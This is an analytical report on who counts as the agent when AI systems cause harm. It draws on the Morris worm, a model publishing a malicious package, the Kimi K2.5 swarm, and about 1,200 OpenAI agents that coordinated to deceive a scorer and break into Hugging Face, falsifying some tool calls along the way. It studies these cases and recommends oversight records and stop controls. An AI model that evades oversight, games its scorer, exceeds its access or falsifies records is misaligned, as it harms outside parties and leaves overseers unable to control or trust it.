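### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The facts come from *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. Morris wanted to show that computer network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed.

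The worm normally didn't copy itself onto a computer that already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to do so one time in seven. He also designed it to end when a computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two. Seven visits between shutdowns would add one extra copy, which would do little harm, but 700 visits would add 100. Morris badly underestimated the number of visits, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

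The worm's behaviour varied with what it found, but it was not adapting, because its rule stayed the same. It kept copying itself at the one-in-seven rate even when this turned out to be far too high, while Morris tried to undo what he had done. He had no stop command, so he and a friend sent an anonymous message telling other programmers how to kill the worm. The network was so congested that the message got through too late. The worm was still part of what Morris was doing by the counterfactual test, but by the control test it had been beyond his control almost from the start.

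A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as amended in 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The section he was convicted under covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access.

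The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. A House report had described the new offence as "malicious damage", and the judges conceded that some of the legislative history arguably favoured Morris. But they gave more weight to the wording and to Congress's reason for requiring intent, which was to protect people who get into a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

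Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley that were on the same network. The judges rejected this too, because he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. They treated the worm's entry into each of those computers as access by Morris. Their decision did not depend on whether he could still control the worm when it got there or whether he knew which computers it would reach.

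The court looked for intent in Morris's design and release of the program, when he still had full control of it, and held him responsible for the losses that followed. Under this approach, unlike the control test, an author doesn't benefit from leaving out the stop command.

### Intent when the author is a model

The *Morris* ruling is hard to apply to Mythos 5 because it requires a person who intended the access. Anthropic wanted its model to break into simulated computers only, and thought the model couldn't reach any others. That looks like the mistaken or careless access that Congress meant to leave out. The model may have come closer to the required intent, since it published the package deliberately, and under *Morris* it doesn't matter that it had never heard of the company it ended up harming. But the judges in 1991 had a human defendant and no reason to consider whether a program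 could be one. Their ruling also interprets only the 1986 text. A civil claim for carelessness wouldn't need this kind of intent, so the gap is mainly in the criminal law.

Suppose a court were willing to treat the model as if it could have intent. A person who sincerely thinks a computer is part of an exercise doesn't intend to break into somebody else's computer. Anthropic reported in July that Mythos 5 was in this position. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and later that the security firms' systems were scripted parts of the exercise.

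By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model received during the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

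The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. A court would have to decide which of these moments counts. The answers are weak evidence, since the model gave them in reruns and they changed with the wording of the question. For example, it admitted possible harm about twice as often when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

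Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the attack was allowed. When the researchers added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. A human defendant who had made the same assumption would argue about authorisation, as Morris did.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame has the same problem, because it averages over the situations that the actor thought possible. Mythos 5's blame for real damage is close to zero if we go by what it wrote when it published the package, but high if we go by what it should have known. The 79% figure is at least a rough measure of what this model could have worked out from the evidence. It doesn't prove that the model knew, since judging one result at a time is easier than keeping track over a long run.

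The people involved have also had to say whose act it was. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, lists the package as the work of "Anthropic's AI agent". In July, Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have checked the tests more carefully, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits Anthropic to repairs but does not admit legal liability. In September, Anthropic traced part of the cause to its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls omitting those exercises a mistake.

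### What to record when an agent writes code

The transcript of the Mythos 5 run covers 1,881 actions and ends where the session timed out. If a copy of the package was still running somewhere at that point, the transcript would not show what it did next. A trip-wire always leaves this gap, because the script can do its job only after its author's transcript ends, and its message then appears only on the board. An overseer therefore needs to keep a record of the code that continues after the transcript ends.

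Agents write a great deal of code that they run once and discard, and nobody could follow all of it. Only code that will leave the agent's machine or still be there when the run ends needs its own record. The overseer should keep an exact copy of every version and note when and where the agent put it. If Anthropic had kept only the last of the three versions of the package, it could not have told a security firm what an earlier one had done.

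The record also needs a name or other identifier that outsiders use for the same code. After an outside researcher suggested which package was Anthropic's, Hakan confirmed it in PyPI's public change log. The log lists the account that created the package. According to the log, PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes, whereas Anthropic had said it was available for about an hour. Quarantine and removal may be separate steps, which would explain the difference. Download statistics showed 19 installations through the standard tool that day, compared with the 15 systems Anthropic reported. As Hakan points out, these methods only help someone who already knows roughly what to look for. An overseer who had noted the package's name when the model published it could have found the quarantine the same day.

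An overseer has to know what will trigger code that waits. The false alarms from the early trip-wires misled other agents because a message from a script looked the same whether the scorer or the script's own author had triggered it. Each script should also record which run left it. Wijk and colleagues checked the coverage of their data by picking 100 messages from the board and looking for the action that wrote each one. For a message from a trip-wire, an overseer should look for the earlier action that set up the script.

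The record should name someone who can stop the code, who will often be neither the agent nor its principal. PyPI could prevent new installations of the package, but only the firms that had already installed it could deal with their copies. Morris knew how to stop his worm but had no quick way to tell the people who could. An expiry date helps, but how much depends on how well the code's author predicts what will happen before then, as the worm's weekly or fortnightly shutdowns showed. If nobody can stop the code once it is running, the overseer has a good reason not to let it start.

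Finally, someone should assess the code separately from the agent's explanation of it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The opposite happened with the internal research model. The system caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when given just the actions and their results. An overseer therefore has to keep the reasoning as well, but shouldn't treat it as settling whether the code is safe.

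For the furniture maker's nightly price checker, all this would fit in a few lines. The entry would list the program's name and version, the server it runs on, the run that created it and the hour it starts. It would also state that the program may read prices and place orders up to a set amount, that it ends on 31 December unless somebody renews it, and that the office manager can switch it off. The company would keep the entry open until the program ended, even if the agent had finished its own work long before.

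## Helper models: the Kimi K2.5 swarm and other delegated work

Unlike the package and the trip-wires, which ran instructions their authors had already written, a helper model receives a task from the agent and works out how to do it. Developers often build this delegation into their products because parallel runs finish sooner than a single run, and because one run can hold only limited text in its context.

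### How the Kimi K2.5 swarm divides its work

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, in January 2026. In its swarm mode, one run acts as the orchestrator, which splits up a task, starts sub-agents and combines their results. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

The orchestrator, not a person, writes the sub-agents' instructions. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it has two tools for this. One creates a sub-agent from a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that set out its role and limits. The other gives a named sub-agent a task. Sub-agents can search and browse the web, but the report lists the two delegation tools only for the orchestrator.

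Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator doesn't receive the full record of searches and pages behind that message. Moonshot regards this as an advantage because it keeps the orchestrator's context from filling up with detail.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page with a timeline of a video game, based on 32 recordings totaling 24 hours. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one for each recording. They saved their analyses as files, which the orchestrator read before creating nine more sub-agents to cut clips. The first sub-agent alone left 82 images in the output folder. An overseer who recorded only the messages would miss most of the material behind the page.

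### Training the orchestrator alone

Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents' weights frozen. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach is trained. The sub-agents ran on earlier versions of the model, small ones at first and larger ones later. Training treated their replies as observations, which puts the sub-agents in the orchestrator's environment, as in a Cartesian model.

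The reason was that some sub-agents may have made mistakes even when the swarm's final answer is right, and most may have done their work well even when it is wrong. Adjusting every sub-agent based on that one result would reward some errors and penalise some good work.

The orchestrator's reward for an attempt at a task was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because otherwise it can learn to do everything itself. This reward alone would encourage it to start many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term rewards the share of assigned tasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term scores the final answer. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the final answer counted.

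Moonshot also limited the time an attempt could take, measured in what it calls critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

The critical steps at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps. The total is 78 steps, but only 41 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two of 20 steps each, the critical steps fall to 21 and the swarm finishes sooner, but an overseer still has 78 steps to read.

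### What the swarm gains

*Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with a single run of the same model on three tests:

| Test | Single run | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single run, and its advantage grew as the target score rose.

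Moonshot made these measurements itself, and it designed the third test to reward dividing up the work. On BrowseComp, a single agent reached 74.9 when it discarded its history each time its context filled up. Most of the gain on that test therefore didn't require sub-agents, though Moonshot reports that the swarm needed fewer critical steps.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, found that K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model tested. But this saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with slightly fewer, apparently because K2.5 gave its sub-agents overlapping work.

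Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the swarm's maximum to 300 sub-agents and about 4,000 steps. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the product now runs on Kimi K3, with the same maximum number of sub-agents. K2.5 is still the more useful case here because Moonshot has described its training publicly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the only public industrial example in its collection whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator this way. The survey uses the K2.6 figures only as evidence of scale.

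### What freezing the sub-agents means for the tests

The training arrangement nearly carries out the counterfactual test, which depends on whose policy adapts. Suppose the furniture maker trained such a swarm to find the cheapest timber, and the sub-agents kept quoting prices without delivery. Some final answers would be wrong, the reward would fall, and training would push the orchestrator towards asking for prices that include delivery. The sub-agents' weights would not change, so given the old instructions they would leave out delivery again. By this test, the sub-agents belong to the orchestrator and its training process, much as the thermostat belonged with its designers.

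This difference between orchestrator and sub-agents disappears in ordinary use. Training has stopped, so both have fixed weights, and in Moonshot's tests the sub-agents also ran on K2.5. Both can still adapt within a run. The orchestrator can assign a task again after reading a poor report, and a sub-agent can try another search when the first fails.

But as far as the published set-up shows, a sub-agent gets no information about what happens to its report, so it would behave the same if the orchestrator used the prices to place orders instead of filling in a table. This doesn't show that the sub-agent is merely a part of the orchestrator, because it might refuse the task if its prompt mentioned the orders.

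The result of the control test changes during the task. The orchestrator has a great deal of control at the start because it writes the sub-agent's entire brief, but neither of its two tools can stop or redirect a sub-agent that is already working. Until the sub-agent replies, the surrounding software sets its limits, and in the BrowseComp tests it allowed each sub-agent 100 steps. The orchestrator was limited to 15 steps in those tests, but it could start a whole group of sub-agents in one step, so its step limit is a poor measure of how much the swarm can do. An overseer who wants to halt the swarm needs a stop command that reaches every sub-agent directly.

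### Agents that analysed the evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also delegated much of their work. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, most very long, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, but only six days at OpenAI. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for patterns and pick out passages for the investigators to read. These agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The investigators estimate they spent about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

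Wijk and colleagues admit that the agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators took some time to catch, and they expect that others remain. The agents' reports were often hard to understand and didn't highlight the most important findings. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent's transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable about deception, or make those agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Better prompts helped somewhat. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that such an investigation wouldn't have been feasible in six days without AI.

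Nesting makes omissions harder to notice. If each level of a tree passes on four out of five important findings, only about half remain after three levels, and the person reading the final summary can't tell what is missing.

The investigators were also cautious because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model they were using to examine the agents' conduct. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected this. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude.

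The three investigators answered for the report, even though they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". They published it under their own names, checked what they could by hand and presented the agents' errors as limitations of their own investigation. Reid and colleagues, who used AI tools to search and summarise literature and to edit their text, state that they take full responsibility for their report and the process that led to it.

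### Weights, goal, operator and record

An agent can also delegate against its developer's wishes. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run consulted an outside chatbot it was not meant to reach, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

The three cases differ in what the helper shares with whoever uses it. Some of the chatbot entries below are inferences based on the fact that it is an outside service.

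| | Weights | Goal | Operator | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5's sub-agents | The same model in use, earlier versions in training | Each has one piece of the orchestrator's task | The same | Separate contexts, which the operator can keep together |
| The investigators' agents | The same as each other, and as some of the agents under investigation | Set by the investigators, who could not be sure the agents kept to it | The investigators directed them, and OpenAI ran the model | Available to the investigators, but too long to check in full |
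| The outside chatbot | Probably different | Probably only to answer | Different | The question and reply on one side, the chatbot's own work on the other |

Shared weights are a poor guide to where an agent ends. Two unrelated customers may use the same model, and when Moonshot replaced small sub-agents with larger ones during training, the new ones did the same job in the swarm. Shared weights are still a reason to expect similar mistakes, which matters when one run checks another.

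A shared goal is closer to what people mean by acting as one agent, but it is hard to verify. The investigators had written their agents' instructions and could read their output, but still couldn't rule out that the agents were pursuing something else. Two parties can also share a goal without either directing the other, as with a clerk who already wants to cancel the order.

A shared record helps an overseer, but it depends on what someone chose to keep. If K2.5's operator deleted the sub-agents' transcripts, the sub-agents would still have done the same work for the same orchestrator.

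### A model that only answers a question

Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop, as K2.5's sub-agents do. By this definition, a model that answers one question directly from its weights is a tool. But whoever asks a chatbot a question may see only the reply, which could look the same whether or not the chatbot searched the web, ran code or consulted other models first. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider a related possibility, that small helper models in a hypothetical swarm are best understood as appendages of the larger ones.

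Under the counterfactual test, a helper model is a separate agent if it would refuse to answer if it knew what the answer was for. But another agent can use the helper like a tool by not telling it the purpose. The question alone may then look harmless, so an overseer should read it together with the asking agent's reasoning.

Monitoring also depends on how far the answer determines what the agent does next. An overseer can test this by changing the answer in a test run. Suppose the furniture maker's agent asks an outside model which supplier to drop, and the model names Northwood. The overseer replaces Northwood with the name of a reliable supplier. If the agent checks the delivery notes and keeps that supplier, it is treating the reply as advice, and a record of the question and answer is probably enough. If the agent drops whichever supplier the reply names, the outside model is in effect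 making the decision, and the overseer also needs to know which model it is, what information it had and whether its provider has changed it.

On this evidence, monitors would do best to treat a model that only returns text as a tool, as long as the agent checks its answers. If the agent stops checking, they should scrutinize the model as they would a separate agent. In both cases, the furniture maker remains responsible for letting its agent act on the answers, just as the investigators remained responsible for findings they could only spot-check.

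### Whether a common operator settles the matter

Treating everything with the same operator as a single agent would avoid most of these distinctions. This is practical because one organisation can keep all the records and stop all the runs, and an injured outsider knows whom to approach. The Air Canada decision shows that this approach can do much to settle liability.

The view depends on what "operator" means. If it means the company that runs the model, OpenAI was the operator of both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agents that analysed the attack. The analysts would be part of the agent they were investigating, which can't be right. It makes more sense to define the operator as whoever directs the work, which places the analysts with the investigators. This definition also suits K2.5, because another company can download the weights and run a whole swarm on its own machines.

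Even this version makes the boundary too narrow when work crosses between organisations. If an agent ended where another operator's system began, a principal could move any part of a task outside its agent by sending it to another firm's model. A single product can also involve several operators. For example, K2.6 introduced a preview feature that lets people and other developers' agents join a swarm.

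Agents with a common operator also don't necessarily work as a unit. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation governs every agent and can intervene anywhere. They devote a chapter to how such systems fail, including failures in how the agents interact.

Identifying the operator also doesn't show which sub-agent made up a price. Moonshot avoided that problem in training by adjusting only the orchestrator. A company correcting a mistake can't do the same, because the orchestrator's instructions may have been good. The company needs each sub-agent's prompt, transcript, files and final message, linked to the orchestrator action that started that sub-agent.

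## The Hugging Face attack: one agent or 1,200?

Moonshot designed K2.5's swarm, in which one orchestrator starts every sub-agent. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a much larger group that nobody had designed. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, each on its own task, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

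Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from two accounts published on 26 August, an independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues and a technical report by OpenAI. The investigators describe a group with coordinators, recruiters, rules and quarrels. Whether the group was one agent or many affects what an overseer should have watched and how much of the harm anyone can trace to a single run.

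### How the group formed

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some tasks appear impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to break in. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the discussion.

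From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs with different budgets, and some runs lasted for days. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become an unsanctioned message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

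The agents' main project was to deceive the program that would score their work. Within hours they had found a forbidden way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the forbidden answer. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around the supposed check, and sharing what they knew didn't correct their mistake.

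The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, with the agents mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a first way into the company's systems and others confirmed it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. By that morning, the eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

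### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget arrived and took over the founder's notes. It reasoned that it should "not own everything" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by the 11th. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

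It was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, though. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software the agents were supposed to break into. The agents it sent to look found no connection. It then seemed to abandon the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Other agents divided the attack into what they called lanes and assigned agents to each.

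Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, agents agreed to disable the software they had to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If it didn't, they couldn't restore the original. The coordinator appointed several long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. Agents that had already seen the forbidden answer were good candidates, because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway.

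One agent promised to carry out such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the reluctant agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut was against the experiment, but that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators couldn't establish whether it carried out the experiment. A different agent gave in even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

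An early volunteer tried something that might permanently crash its run. It promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that it was gone and warned everyone not to try the same thing.

### Names, disputes and signatures

The agents gave themselves names, often based on their task numbers. They also developed rules under which an agent could own a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

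The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and wondered whether the culprit was reckless or malicious.

Anyone could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as somebody else and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. These signatures let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder was. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Most of the agents had stopped the day before, so signatures played no part in organising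 the main attack.

### Reasons for joining and refusing

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had reduced safeguards in this attack. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

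| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

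The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly because of solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference affects how far the agents shared an aim, because knowledge of the scorer would help every agent on the board, while the solution to one task helps only agents with that task.

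The agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond their instructions. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another kept attacking but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, which it thought would be unethical. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed.

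The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. At least one posted its concern on the message board instead, as if the board were the authority to report to.

### The case for one agent

The group looked like a single attacker to Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a timeline in which Hugging Face describes one autonomous agent that spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The company had recovered roughly 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its logs but still wrote of "the agent's point of view". It had little reason to describe more than one agent, since the actions built on one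 another and served one purpose.

Most of the agents also had the same weights, and they understood each other easily. The founder's first message was a few abbreviated words in capitals that would have meant little to an outsider. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents grasp messages like this at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents also had the same ideas independently. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other, and the second agent doesn't seem to have known about the first one's mailbox.

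The group divided the work and achieved things that no run could have achieved alone. For example, it learned about the scorer from trip-wires, which were no use to the agents that set them. The investigators think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones. They also point out that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

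Many agents put the group ahead of themselves, and the investigators noticed none that did only its own work and left the shared work to others. In SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace explains that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. OpenAI calls the group a collective and describes the attack as the first known case of such a collective acting offensively without authorisation.

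### The case for many

Shared weights can't be what made the group one agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, and only about 1,200 found the board. Many of the rest presumably ran on the same two models but had nothing to do with the attack, so most copies of the group's main model may not have been involved. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part even though their weights differed from the main model's. On 19 July, agents on a third model continued the group's work, using material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

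Each agent had its own task, budget and transcript, and expected its own score. The agents therefore had to ask, persuade and pressure one another. A few traded favours. For example, one offered to watch over another's software if the other did the same. It is also hard to see how a single agent could impersonate itself, or why it would sign messages to itself.

The agents in the attack looked more like members of a loose movement than parts of a company. A company's employees also argue, sign documents and refuse instructions, and people still treat the company as one actor. But a company has somebody who can commit it to a course of action, and a procedure for replacing that person. Many agents on the board tried to coordinate the others, but no agent's instructions bound the rest. The attack lost most of its force once the leading coordinators stopped on 12 July, though some habits survived,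 since a later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up signing.

Even within a single run, an agent's memory wasn't always continuous. The software around the agents sometimes reset, which wiped an agent's recent history but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but couldn't remember sending. If being one agent requires a continuous memory, 1,200 isn't quite the right count either.

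On balance, the evidence favours many agents that had organised themselves. That doesn't mean an overseer should watch them one at a time.

### The three tests

The causal test connects almost every agent on the board to the attack, since one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did within hours. It also connects the OpenAI staff who launched the runs and the designers whose test included impossible tasks. Each agent's individual contribution is less clear. If the founder had never posted its request, a different board might have worked just as well, because other agents had set one up about five hours earlier, and similar boards had appeared during training since May.

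The agents mostly count as separate under the counterfactual test. The agent that recognised the attack as malicious stayed out, and the volunteers weighed what they stood to lose. These agents responded to the consequences of their own actions, as the purchasing clerk would, whereas a script would have continued whatever its effects were.

The method of Kenton and colleagues assigns decisions that serve a shared utility to a single agent. At the start, every agent on the board had its own score to protect. An agent that thought its score was lost, but kept working for the others, had only the group's aim left. The method would count all such agents as one, while a newcomer with a fair chance at its own task would remain separate. The boundary would therefore shift whenever an agent gave up on its own task. This result is strange, but it is consistent with the recruiters' choice of agents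 that had little left to lose.

The test also points to the process that trained the models. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which reinforced the habit. It believes the habit began with an official collaboration tool, which agents learned to do without. Because the tendency to build message boards came from training, it remained after OpenAI took an earlier board offline in early July and replaced the system that held it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

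Under the control test, the group was outside the boundary of every agent on the board. The coordinator could make requests, but other agents could delay, refuse or ignore them, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. OpenAI had far more control, because it could end the runs. Control here means potential influence, so OpenAI had it even before it knew the group existed. The company is now developing tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, which would let its staff stop a whole group at once.

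### One seven-hundredth each

In Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), k is the fewest other changes that make an agent critical. Suppose that each of the 700 agents would have been enough to break into Hugging Face alone. Taking one of them away changes nothing. The outcome depends on that agent only after one has removed the other 699, so k is 699 and each agent's degree of responsibility is

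1/(699 + 1) = 1/700

or about 0.14%. In this case the degrees happen to add up to 1.

Each agent's degree of responsibility depends heavily on how many agents the attack is assumed to have needed. If it needed any 100 of the 700, an agent would become critical only after 600 others were removed, so each would have a degree of 1/601. If it needed all 700, each would have a degree of 1. The real attack fits none of these cases, because the agents did different things. The agent that found the first way in also made an earlier discovery that the attack relied on, while some others may have joined only briefly. Nobody knows how soon another agent would have made the same discoveries.

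The assumption also holds only if the model leaves out which agent broke in first. If the record shows that one agent broke in before the others could have, the others are like Billy, whose rock arrived after the bottle had broken. They are not causes of that break-in, although they may be causes of what happened afterwards.

Whichever figure is used, a small degree of responsibility is a poor guide to how bad the act was or how much anyone should answer for it. An overseer who judged each run by its share could conclude that none of them mattered. The figure is small because the model has a separate variable for every run. With a single variable for whether the group attacked, the degree is 1. It is also 1 for OpenAI's decision to run the test that week, assuming nothing else would have led to the same break-in. Splitting a job among more runs therefore lowers each run's degree of responsibility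 but not the company's.

### How far to trust the record

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later part of this period as the scope. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model itself because OpenAI had locked it away.

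The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though many transcripts have gaps and some agents also communicated elsewhere. When they checked 100 messages, they found the likely author of all but one. The figure of 700 attackers is approximate because it comes from an AI classifier that went through all the transcripts.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain tool calls that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more skilful falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither report explains the difference. The investigators' finding is more specific,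 since they counted the transcripts and described examples.

The AI analysts may also have made the agents look better coordinated than they were, which matters for deciding whether they were one agent or many. The estimates of the coordinator's share of assignments depend on the analysts' classifications, but the disputes and signed messages are visible on the board itself.

### What a review of single runs misses

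If an overseer read only the transcript of an agent that disabled the software it was supposed to break into and then failed its task, the agent would seem to have made a clumsy mistake. The board would show that a recruiter had asked for the experiment and that other agents were waiting for the result. The reason for the action, the action itself and its benefit are in three separate records.

The investigators had this problem themselves. In their second period at OpenAI, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues report that when OpenAI traced some 300 messages about the attack, only about a quarter came from agents in that set. At that stage, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They also thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, referred to a stage in some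 project. They learned that it was a name, usually the coordinator's, only after they received about 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set.

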